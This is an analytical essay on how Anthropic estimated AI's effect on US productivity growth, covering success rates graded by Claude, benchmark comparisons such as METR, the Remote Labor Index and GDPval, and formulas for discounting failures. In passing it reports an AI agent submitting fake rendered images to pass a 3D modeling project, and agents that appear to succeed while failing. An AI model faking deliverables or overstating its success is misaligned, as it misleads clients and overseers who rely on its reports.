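When capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker, both grow by 1.8 points, because 1.08 + 0.4 × 1.8 is 1.8. If capital per worker doesn't respond, output per worker grows by only 1.08 points.

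So 0.72 of the 1.8 points come from additional capital, about as much as the success adjustment removed. The assumption that companies will add this capital is common for long periods. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's working paper *Miracle or Myth?*, which the OECD post of the same title summarizes, reports a similar gap between AI's effect on TFP (0.25 to 0.6 points) and on labor productivity (0.4 to 0.9). The assumption is less certain within a decade, since companies would have to finance and build the extra capital while still adopting AI.

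### A rule for small changes applied to large ones

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small improvements, and a fivefold speedup is large. Baqaee and Farhi show that the theorem still holds for large changes in the special case of a Cobb–Douglas economy, where each activity's share of spending stays the same however productive it becomes. Anthropic in effect assumes this case by using fixed weights with logarithms.

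The formula assumes that a programmer who spends 23% of the week writing code will still spend 23% of it that way after AI makes the work five times as fast. The programmer then produces five times as much code, and the formula puts the rise in total output per hour at about 45%. If the employer instead needs code and the programmer's other work in the same proportions as before, AI only shortens the time the work takes, and output per hour rises by about half as much.

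Baqaee and Farhi find that when industries depend on one another's products, large improvements raise output less than Hulten's theorem implies, and large setbacks reduce it more. They calculate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, compared with the 0.23% that the theorem implies. Industries with slow productivity growth also grew as a share of the US economy between 1948 and 2014, which reduced total TFP growth over the period by 20 percentage points. When customers can easily switch to the firms that have improved the most, large improvements raise output more than the theorem implies.

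The US economy doesn't meet the condition of undistorted markets either. In an essay for the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021), Baqaee reports an estimate that eliminating markups, the amounts by which firms' prices exceed their costs, would have raised US TFP by about 20% in 2015. Anthropic's estimate implies a TFP gain of about 11% over a decade. When markups have such large effects, wages are an imperfect guide to what a task is worth. The true gain could be larger or smaller than 1.8 points, depending partly on whether AI shifts workers toward firms that were producing too little or too much.

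## Success rates judged from Claude conversations

Appel and colleagues needed a success rate for every O*NET task in their samples to discount the baseline estimate for failure. As with the time estimates, they got these rates by asking Claude, which read each transcript and judged whether it had completed the task. Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records successful.

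### How Claude graded the transcripts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded success as yes or no, and it had also done most of the work it was grading. Anthropic's data documentation describes the grade only as whether the task was successfully completed, but an online appendix to the report contains the full prompt. Appel and colleagues had Claude write out its reasoning before giving time estimates, because this substantially improved the answers, but they asked only for the verdict on success.

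Anthropic tested several versions of the question it used to ask Claude whether a conversation had succeeded. For Claude.ai, it compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, which it could read because the users had submitted feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. Claude's answers to a simple question about success matched human ratings better than its answers to a more elaborate one.

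The report gives no figure for how often Claude and the researcher agreed. Appel and colleagues note that neither set of test data fully represents real traffic. People who leave feedback may have had unusually good or bad conversations, which are easier to grade than the ones in between.

Appel and colleagues claim only "directional accuracy" for the new measures. If Claude judges 78% of one kind of request successful and 61% of another, the first kind probably succeeds more often, but neither number is exact. They were able to compare their time and schooling measures with outside data, but they report no such check for the success measure.

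Directional accuracy is enough for ranking tasks, but the growth calculation multiplies each task's gain by its success rate, so it needs the rates themselves to be accurate. Suppose a grader passes 90% of real successes but also 40% of failures. A measured rate of 67% would then mean a true rate of 54%, and a measured 49% would mean a true rate of only 18%. The tasks would still be in the right order, but both measured rates would be too high, and the true gap between them would be twice the measured gap.

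### Which requests succeed

| Sample or group | Task success rate |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 67% |
| Personal life management | 78% |
| Developing, debugging and optimizing software | 61% |
| Tasks requiring less than a high school education | 70% |
| College-level tasks | 66% |
| All API records | 49% |

The schooling figures refer to the education needed to understand the user's prompt. Answering basic questions about a product is at the low end, and developing an analysis plan is at college level. The four-point drop is small. Appel and colleagues find that complex tasks still have the larger gains after allowing for failure, because speedups grow with the schooling required.

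The 18-point gap between Claude.ai and the API is harder to explain. The API sample's larger share of software work, which fails more often, accounts for little of it. Computer and mathematical tasks make up a third of the Claude.ai sample and nearly half of the API sample. If all such tasks on Claude.ai succeeded 61% of the time, an increase to the API's share would lower Claude.ai's overall success rate by only about one point.

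Claude estimates that the API tasks are shorter than those on Claude.ai, averaging 1.7 hours of human work compared with 3.1, although Anthropic's summary calls the API tasks typically more challenging. Appel and colleagues suggest a better explanation for the lower API success rate, which is that Claude.ai users can clarify what they want and correct mistakes as they go, while an API record ends before the user can respond.

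### Longer tasks fail more often

In the API sample, success falls from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declines more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. That figure is an extrapolation, and the decline may not stay linear.

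Both lines are based on averages for whole O*NET tasks, not on individual conversations. "Modifying software to correct errors" is a single point on the chart, though it includes everything from fixing a missing bracket to a week of repairs. If long repairs usually fail and short ones usually succeed, averaging them hides much of the effect of length. The hours are also Claude's estimates, which have the errors found with the software tickets.

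Appel and colleagues compare these results with METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is likely to complete half the time. METR had estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 2 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the API line and 19 hours for Claude.ai.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group tests AI agents on more than a hundred tasks it chose, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. Each agent then works alone on every task six times. METR scores the results automatically and fits a curve of success against human time.

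Claude.ai users, by contrast, choose which tasks to bring to Claude and can break a large job into pieces. Someone who builds a 19-hour project over 40 messages corrects Claude 40 times. The 19 hours therefore describe joint work by a person and Claude, and don't mean Claude could do 19 hours of work unsupervised.

The difference between 2 hours and 3.5 hours is too small to explain with any confidence. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that a systematic error in the human times, if it were as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Sonnet 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from under an hour to more than four and a half hours. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

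The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In March 2025, the METR paper that introduced the measure (Ziegler, Barnes and Chan, 2025) reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November, public models were still improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and development, and their abilities were getting harder to measure. The failure rates behind the success-adjusted estimates come from a much weaker generation of models.

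A longer horizon doesn't carry over directly to ordinary work. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. The people it timed were new to the project, so they were slower than an experienced employee would be. It also found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

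Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside their own companies. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which is based on other benchmark scores.

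### Paid projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including 3D modeling, architecture, data analysis and video. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from work by 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. Human judges compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index is the share of projects that pass.

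When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the update, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% at high effort.

Some of the rise comes from how people run the models. In the July round, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was up to $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

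In the autumn of 2025, human judges accepted the best AI agent's work on 2.5% of freelance projects, while Claude rated 67% of its own conversations successful. Lenient grading could explain only part of that gap, because the work was so different. The median freelance project took a professional 11.5 hours. Many projects required specialist software, and the agent had to deliver finished files without a user to steer it. Few people would give a chatbot such a project and expect it to finish the whole thing.

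Success rates also depend on the standard used to judge the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. The work of the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. This is not directly comparable to Claude.ai's 67%, which is the share of tasks completed. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

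*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, counts a task as passed only if it scores at least 85% overall and reaches a minimum on every criterion. Across 23 combinations of agent and model, 32% of 1,771 runs passed, and many failed even where average scores were high. The best combinations, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, passed 55%. Both models are much newer than Sonnet 4.5, which passed 67% of Claude.ai conversations, so a higher success rate can easily reflect an easier test.

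| Measure | Who chose the tasks | How success is decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai sample | Users | Claude reads the conversation | 67% (November 2025) |
| API sample | Customers | Claude reads one prompt and response | 49% (November 2025) |
| METR time horizon | METR | Automatic scoring | 50% at about 2 hours (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Researchers | People judge the finished work | 2.5% (October 2025), 41.3% (November 2026) |
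| *EverydayBench* | Researchers | Score of 85% and a minimum on each criterion | 55% for the best agents (November 2026) |

None of these rates could replace Anthropic's in the growth calculation, which needs a success rate for each O*NET task when a person and Claude do it together. The three benchmarks measure agents working alone on a fixed list of jobs. They are more useful for showing how far a grader's verdict can differ from the true result.

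### Which way the errors run

A model that grades its own work probably passes too much of it. The Center for AI Safety tested AI judges on the Remote Labor Index and concluded that they could not replace human ones. 新智元 reports that an automated judge calibrated on older models overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's by about 2.5 times, although it ranked the models roughly correctly. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake rendered images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry.

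The threefold error is so large because the true score was so low. GPT-5.5 passed 6.3% of projects, and a judge that correctly passes all of those and wrongly passes 13% of the failures will roughly triple the score. The same leniency would require a much smaller correction to Anthropic's rates, though one still worth making. If Claude graded Anthropic's samples that leniently, the true rates would be about 62% on Claude.ai and 41% on the API.

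Other evidence points to a larger error. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites for users, each user rates the work after seeing the agent's final reply and the tabs it left open. Across seven models, users rated between 42% and 64% of failed tasks as done, with 58% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Claude can't have passed 58% of the failures in the API records. If it had, and had passed at least as large a share of the successes, the overall rate would have been at least 58%, but it was 49%. Claude could have been that lenient on Claude.ai, where the measured rate was higher.

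Mistakes that surface only after the conversation also push the success rate up. Claude may write a contract clause that reads well but causes a dispute a year later, and the transcript will still look like a success. When users in *PersonaCUABench* could also see what the agent had changed on the website, they counted only 21% to 38% of failed tasks as done, though these ratings cover only tasks that change something on the site. The improvement suggests that many wrong verdicts come from missing evidence rather than poor judgment. If so, a better grader reading the same transcripts would still miss those failures.

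Success is also easier to judge when the goal of the work is known exactly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that appear to succeed when they have failed, includes a condition in which the judge receives the user's scenario, a list of expected actions and the evaluation criteria. Claude.ai users rarely provide any of these, so Claude has to infer from the conversation what counted as success.

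Claude might also underestimate the success rate. A user who gets a good answer often just leaves, and Claude could mistake the abrupt ending for a failure.

For the API, judging a single exchange could bias the rate either way. A correct first step may look like an unfinished task, which would make the rate too low. But each step can also look fine while the whole job fails, which would make the rate too high. If a job has ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Coding is especially prone to this problem because Claude Code splits its work into many small API calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing more of its usage as long-running agent sessions, which chat transcripts no longer fully capture.

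Finally, people avoid giving Claude tasks they expect it to fail. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the observed success rates higher than Claude would achieve across all the tasks people might give it. The growth estimate still applies these rates to work that today's users don't give Claude.

Selection also makes the rate a poor measure of progress. When a better model comes out, users may bring it harder work, so the measured rate could stay at 67% while Claude improves a great deal. The same behavior may explain why success is lower in countries where people write more sophisticated prompts. Appel and colleagues suggest that educated users there may attempt harder tasks.

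Most of these errors make the Claude.ai rate too high. The API rate could be too high or too low, because a single exchange doesn't show how the job turned out.

### Experienced users succeed more often

Success rates also vary with users' experience. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared February conversations from people who had signed up at least six months earlier with those from everyone else. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

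Experienced users might have been bringing easier tasks. To check, Anthropic compared experienced and newer users within the same O*NET task and the same narrow group of requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies. The gap in success rates shrank to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, coursework or personal life, the gap was about 4 points.

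The report's summary describes the advantage as a "10% higher success rate", a relative figure that matches a 5-point gap only if newer users succeed about half the time. If they succeeded 67% of the time, a 5-point gap would be a relative increase of about 7%.

Anthropic thinks people may learn to use Claude better with practice. Experienced users do go back and forth with Claude more and are less likely to hand over a whole task at once. But early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have quit and dropped out of the data. Claude's grading could also contribute, because practiced users may state their goals more clearly, which would make it easier for Claude to recognize that it had met them.

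Following the same people over time would help separate learning from the other explanations. If learning is the cause, success rates could rise by a few points as today's newcomers gain experience, even without better models. An influx of new users would lower the average.

### Effective AI coverage

Appel and colleagues also used success rates to revise their estimate of which jobs AI affects most. Their earlier measure, task coverage, is the share of an occupation's listed tasks that appear in Claude conversations. By that measure, 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered, up from 36% in the first Economic Index report. But task coverage weights a task that takes five minutes a week the same as one that takes four days, and it doesn't account for whether Claude does either well.

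Effective AI coverage is meant to be the share of a worker's day that Claude could do successfully. Appel and colleagues multiply each task's success rate by the share of working time the task takes, adjusted for how often workers do it, and then add up the results.

Data entry workers illustrate the difference between task coverage and effective coverage. Only two of their nine listed tasks appear in Claude conversations, so their task coverage is 22%. But one of the two, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up more of their time than any other task, and Claude has a high success rate on it. To use invented numbers, if that task fills 70% of the week and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time, while the other fills 5% and Claude succeeds at it 60% of the time, effective coverage would be 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 59%. That is more than two and a half times their task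 coverage.

The measure lowers the figure for other occupations. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time. Anthropic also lists teachers and software developers as less affected than their task coverage implies.

Effective coverage has the same weaknesses as the success rates and time shares used to calculate it. It counts any task with at least 15 conversations in the sample, whereas the growth estimates require at least 200. It also measures how much of a job Claude could do rather than how much time Claude would save. Radiologists rank high because Claude often succeeds at interpreting diagnostic images, their main task, but the November study estimated a time saving of only 20% for checking such images.

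## How failure rates cut the estimate

To turn the success rates into a lower growth estimate, Anthropic added one factor to its formula. It multiplied the logarithm of each task's speedup by the task's success rate, and only then applied the weights and added up the results:

Gain in output per worker = the sum, over all tasks, of (occupation's share of US wages) × (task's share of the occupation's working time) × (task success rate) × ln(speedup)

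If Claude always succeeds at a task, the estimate counts the task's full gain. It counts half the gain if Claude succeeds 50% of the time, and none if Claude always fails.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI, a speedup of 5. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. Multiplying that by Claude.ai's average success rate of 67% gives a discounted gain of 1.08, which is the logarithm of 2.9. The formula therefore counts the speedup as 2.9, as if the task took about 20 minutes with AI instead of 12. At the API's 49% success rate, the speedup falls to 2.2 and the time rises to about 27 minutes.

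In its main text, Anthropic describes this step as multiplying "time savings" by success rates, and it explains in a footnote that the savings are differences in logarithms. Discounting the percentage of time saved instead would cut the gain more. An 80% saving multiplied by 67% is about 54%, which would leave 28 minutes of work on a one-hour task, a speedup of 2.2.

### Why the cut is close to the failure rate

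If every task had the same success rate, the estimate would be multiplied by that rate. For Claude.ai, 1.8 × 0.67 is about 1.2, the figure Anthropic published. For the API, 1.8 × 0.49 is about 0.9, slightly below the published 1.0.

Even allowing for rounding, the API tasks must have kept between 51% and 60% of their gain, which is more than 49%. The likely reason is that the 49% figure gives every record equal weight, while the growth formula weights tasks by wages, working time and speedup.

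In an invented example, one task accounts for 90 of 100 records and succeeds 45% of the time, while another accounts for the remaining 10 and succeeds 65% of the time. The success rate across all 100 records is 47%. But if the two tasks have the same speedup and make up equal shares of US wages, the formula weights them equally and keeps 55% of their combined gain.

Something similar probably happened in the API sample, where debugging alone makes up about a tenth of the records. The most heavily used tasks seem to fail more often than the tasks that count most toward growth. The 49% also covers rare tasks, which the growth formula leaves out.

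Because the discount is proportional, each percentage point in the success rate changes the estimate by about 0.02 points of annual growth. If everyone achieved the 5-point advantage that Anthropic found among experienced users in March 2026, the estimate would rise by about 0.1 points. If Claude graded as leniently as the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the true success rates would be 62% and 41%, and the estimates would fall to about 1.1 and 0.8 points.

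Better reliability could at most return the estimate to 1.8 points, which would take a success rate of 100%. For the estimate to go higher, AI would need to produce larger speedups or help with more tasks.

### Anthropic's case for the discount

Anthropic acknowledges other ways to adjust for failure. It justifies its method by assuming that each task consists of sub-tasks, that AI succeeds at only some of them, and that workers use it only for those. The success rate then represents the share of the task that workers hand to AI.

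Even on these assumptions, the discount is exact only if the elasticity of substitution between the sub-tasks is one. This elasticity measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When it equals one, the worker keeps spending 67% of the time on the part that AI speeds up and produces five times as much of it. The extra output partly makes up for the slow remainder, and total output per hour rises by a factor of 5^0.67, or 2.9.

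In many tasks, doing more of the work that AI speeds up can't replace the rest. Suppose the hour goes into a market report, with about 40 minutes of writing and 20 minutes of phone calls to collect prices. AI cuts the writing to 8 minutes, but the calls still take 20, and five times as much text would not replace them. The total is about 28 minutes, a speedup of 2.2. Discounting the percentage of time saved gives the same result.

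A bigger problem is that the sub-task argument assumes workers know where AI works and never try it elsewhere. But in every failure Anthropic measured, someone had tried Claude, and Claude judged that the attempt had failed. The argument leaves out the time those attempts took.

The success rate also measures the share of conversations that succeed, which may differ from the share of a task's working time that AI can handle. If Claude succeeds in two out of three conversations about contracts, but the third contract takes as long as the other two combined, Claude has handled only half of the working time.

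### When someone has to redo the work

A simple alternative is to assume that a person tries AI once and, if it fails, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is the time with AI plus the failure rate multiplied by the time without it. For the 60-minute task at 67% success, that is 31.8 minutes (12 + 0.33 × 60), a speedup of 1.9. At 49% success, it is 42.6 minutes, a speedup of 1.4.

This figure differs from the market report's by only 4 minutes, the average time lost on failed attempts (a third of 12 minutes). The sub-task argument omits those minutes because it involves no failed attempts.

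If the worker also spends 10 minutes each time checking whether the AI's work is good enough, the expected time at a 67% success rate rises to 41.8 minutes and the speedup falls to 1.4. At 49%, the speedup is only 1.1. The worker would finish faster without AI if checking took more than about 28 minutes at the 67% success rate, or about 17 minutes at 49%.

Anthropic's discount can never turn a speedup into a slowdown. If Claude succeeded on only 10% of attempts at this task, the discount would still give a speedup of 1.2. But under the redo rule, the task would take 66 minutes even with no time spent on checking, 6 more than without AI.

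After a failure, trying again with AI may be faster than redoing everything by hand. If each attempt takes 12 minutes and has the same 67% chance of success, the worker needs about 1.5 attempts on average. That comes to 18 minutes, a speedup of 3.4, which is larger than the speedup under Anthropic's discount.

METR's rule for its Claude Code transcripts, which counts failed work as zero minutes of human time, gives the same speedup of 3.4. With 67% success, every 12 minutes of work counts as 40 minutes of human time on average. This measures how much accepted work people get per hour, assuming that nobody goes back to finish failed jobs.

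The table applies each rule to the 60-minute task. The last two columns show what the baseline growth estimate of 1.8 points would become if every task had this speedup and success rate.

| Rule for failures | Speedup at 67% success | Speedup at 49% success | Points a year at 67% | Points a year at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Retry with AI until it works | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
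| Anthropic's discount | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sub-task times add up | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Redo every failure by hand | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Redo by hand, plus 10 minutes of checking | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The choice of rule matters more than the difference between Claude.ai and the API. Replacing Anthropic's discount with the assumption that every failure is redone lowers the estimate by about half a point at either success rate. The result barely depends on the speedup in the example. With a speedup of 12 instead of 5, the redo rule gives about 0.6 points for Claude.ai and 0.4 for the API.

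Retrying may suit some API traffic better than redoing, because a company's software can easily send a request again. But the software has to recognize the failure, and a new attempt needs a real chance of working. If Claude failed because it lacked a document or can't do that kind of work, more attempts may fail too.

### Review and redoing in GDPval

OpenAI had used a redo rule a few months before Anthropic's revision. Its paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Experienced professionals designed the tasks from their own work. Other professionals compared the models' output with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

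Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks for the speed calculation. Experts reported needing 404 minutes on average to do a task, and other professionals checked these reports. Reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes, based on how long graders spent the first time they assessed a task. A model "won" if the grader preferred its work to the human's.

Their basic rule assumes that an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

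Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and won 39% of the comparisons. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 without AI.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup without review or redoing | Try once, then do it by hand | Retry until it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
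| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as the expert, but Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that using it makes the expert only 12% faster. GPT-4o works even faster but slows the expert down. Model speed hardly matters because reviewing one attempt takes 27% of the time needed to do the task. A model's win rate has to be slightly higher than 27% before using it saves any time.

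Retrying can increase either the time saved or the time lost. GPT-4o would need eight attempts on average, and the expert would spend almost two hours reviewing each one, so the task would take more than twice as long as it would without the model. GPT-5 succeeds often enough for repeated attempts to save time.

The 90-fold speedup leaves out all human time, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's fivefold speedup, which includes the time users spend reading and reviewing. When GDPval's review time is included, GPT-5's speedup is about 3.6-fold before accounting for failures. Anthropic's discount would lower that to 1.6, while the redo rule lowers it to 1.12.

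*GDPval*'s speedups are so low partly because it defines failure strictly. A model's output counts as a failure if the grader preferred the expert's version, even if a client could have used the model's. Patwardhan and colleagues note that they also over-penalize the models by keeping the win rate and review time fixed. In practice, a professional would improve the prompt after a failed attempt and get quicker at reviewing. The researchers also leave out the time it takes to review human work and the possibility that the human's version is bad too.

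The calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, and counting them would lower the estimated gains. The tasks also came with full instructions, whereas at work people often have to find out what is needed first. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI gave it shorter prompts with less context.

*HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for AI image editing, applies a similar rule to work that is much quicker to check. It counts the price of each attempt plus 20 seconds of a person's time to inspect the image, which comes to about 28 cents at $50 an hour. It allows at most four attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, the user makes 1.9 attempts on average, and about 6% of tasks remain unsolved after the fourth. Retrying is an easy choice when a check takes 20 seconds, but often not when it takes 109 minutes.

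### How much of a failed attempt is usable

Both the redo rule and GDPval assume that a failed attempt is worth nothing. In practice, people often keep most of a draft and fix the rest. With GDPval's figures, GPT-5's speedup could be anywhere from 1.12, if the expert starts again from scratch, to 3.56, if fixing the failed draft takes no time.

OpenAI's data suggest that starting again is often unnecessary. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (roughly 3% were "catastrophic"), and in 23% the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

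Bad and catastrophic outputs occurred in about 18% of all tasks (29% of the 61% that lost). If the expert had to redo only those tasks, the expected time would fall from 360 to 185 minutes, and the speedup would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2. This assumes that clients would accept work that is usable but weaker than an expert's.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide whether to give a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. In the basic version, a worker who finds an error redoes the whole task. An extension allows for partial repairs by multiplying the effort of redoing the task by a factor between zero and one. Lowering the factor from 1 to 0.8 barely changed the quality of the work in the model.

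The repair factor makes more difference to time. In the 60-minute example at 67% success, a factor of 0.8 reduces the expected time from 31.8 to 27.8 minutes, and a factor of 0.5 reduces it to 21.9. To get the 20 minutes implied by Anthropic's discount, the factor has to be about 0.42. At 49% success, it has to be 0.5.

Anthropic's discount therefore gives the same result as assuming that repairing a failed attempt takes a little less than half as long as doing the task from scratch. That is plausible for an essay with a weak section or a spreadsheet with one wrong formula, but less so for a software fix that doesn't work, because the programmer may have to understand the AI's code before replacing it. The discount is more optimistic for tasks with larger speedups. With a speedup of 12 and a success rate of 67%, it gives the same result as assuming that repair takes about a third as long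 as doing the task from scratch.

Anthropic's data can't show which repair time is right, because Claude graded success only as yes or no. A contract with one missing clause and a contract for the wrong country could both count as failures.

### Errors that nobody catches

If Claude misses a mistake when it grades a conversation, the task counts as a success and keeps its full gain. But someone may later have to find and correct the mistake and deal with its consequences. If 2% of tasks contained an error that took ten hours to fix, that would add 12 minutes to the average task, as much time as the AI-assisted work takes in the 60-minute example.

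*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, describes a small experiment that shows how trust affects checking and missed errors. AI models reviewed drafts of client briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, every reviewer looked up at least some of the figures. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewers looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

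The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work, assuming, as the instructions stated, that each wrong figure that got through added 600 minutes. Checking less would have saved time overall only if each error added less than about 95 minutes. Both the checking times and the later work come from the experiment's assumptions, and people may behave differently from AI reviewers, so the exact numbers don't carry over to an office. But measuring time only until the user accepts the draft would have made the less careful reviewers look more productive.

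None of the rules in the table, not even the redo rule, subtracts anything for failures that nobody notices. Missed errors may do almost no harm in a brainstorming session, but in a tax return or a medical letter they could outweigh all the time saved.

### What the time estimates already include

Making separate deductions for failure and for checking could count some of the same time twice, because the estimated time with AI in Anthropic's November study already allows for reviewing output, iterating and trying out suggestions outside the chat.

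Suppose a user asks for a formula, finds that it doesn't work and gets a correct one on the third attempt, after 12 minutes. Those 12 minutes already include both failed attempts and the time it took to notice them. Claude would probably judge the conversation successful, so the failures would not also lower the success rate. Reducing the estimate separately for the two failures would be wrong, because it would count them twice.

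For the same reason, the 10 minutes of checking in the table should cover only checks that the time estimate missed. If 5 of those minutes are already included in the 12 minutes, the correct total at 67% success is 36.8 minutes, not 41.8, and the speedup is 1.6 instead of 1.4.

Anthropic's discount may count some failures twice. The estimated time without AI is for the tasks the assistant did, so if Claude wrote a report but failed to produce the charts, the estimate might cover only the writing, say 40 minutes instead of 60. The missing charts would then already have lowered the speedup, and marking the conversation as a failure would reduce the gain again by lowering the task's success rate. The prompt for these estimates has no rule for unfinished work, and Anthropic hasn't reported how speedups differ between successful and failed conversations.

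The overlap is probably smaller in the API sample. Each record contains only one exchange, so a user's second and third attempts don't appear in the record's time estimate. But a failed exchange may still lead to a success a few seconds later, in which case removing its whole gain cuts the estimate too much.

### Whether the discount is large enough

Anthropic introduced the adjustment in response to the criticism that having to validate AI output reduces workers' productivity gains. However, the discount is based on Claude's success rate and doesn't measure time spent on validation. If Claude succeeded every time but the user needed half an hour to confirm each result, the discount would be zero. The revised figures therefore still omit any checking time that the November estimates missed.

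The adjustment corrects the assumption that a failed conversation saves as much time as a successful one. That was the most obvious error in the baseline, and removing a third or more of the gain is a reasonable first correction. That cut would be large enough, or even too large, if people can usually fix failed attempts quickly and the time estimates already include most of the time spent iterating.

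The discount for Claude.ai is more likely too small than too large. Claude probably grades its own work leniently, and the calculation doesn't account for errors found later. When people must finish the work to a professional standard, the effort needed to repair it is probably closer to GDPval's figure than to zero. The 1.2 points are therefore better read as an estimate with a moderate allowance for failure than as a cautious one.

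The API figure is harder to estimate because it depends on how customers handle failures. If their software catches failures and retries successfully, 1.0 is about right or somewhat low. If employees have to redo the failed half by hand, the figure is probably closer to 0.4, based on the table.

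## What happens when some tasks cannot be sped up

In January, Anthropic made a second correction to account for the parts of a job that AI does not speed up. It gives the example of teachers, who may plan lessons faster with AI but spend the same number of hours in the classroom.

Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week, 10 on lesson plans and 30 with students, and AI makes planning five times as fast. In the baseline calculation, output per hour rises 50%. But if the classes need only as many plans as before, the same work takes 32 hours, and output per hour rises 25%. Classroom teaching is a bottleneck task because the job needs it and AI doesn't speed it up.

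### The formula for a whole job

To allow for bottlenecks, Anthropic first calculated a speedup for each occupation:

Speedup of the occupation = (Σ w × s^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In this formula, w is a task's share of working time, s is its speedup, and Σ sums over the occupation's tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to the tasks within a job. When σ is below one, the tasks are complements, and the slow ones limit the gains from speeding up the others. When it is above one, extra output from the fast tasks can largely make up for the slow ones. At one, the formula reduces to the baseline calculation. Anthropic then weighted the occupations by wages and added them up as before.

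The table applies the formula to a job split equally between a task with a speedup of 5 and a task with no speedup.

| σ | Calculation | Speedup of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / (0.5/5 + 0.5/1) | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5^0.5 × 1^0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | (0.5 × 5^(1/3) + 0.5 × 1)^3 | 2.5 |

When tasks are complements, small improvements to the slow task matter a lot. At σ = 0.5, making the slow task 10% faster raises the job's speedup from 1.67 to 1.80. Doubling the fast task's speed, from 5 to 10, raises it only slightly more, to 1.82.

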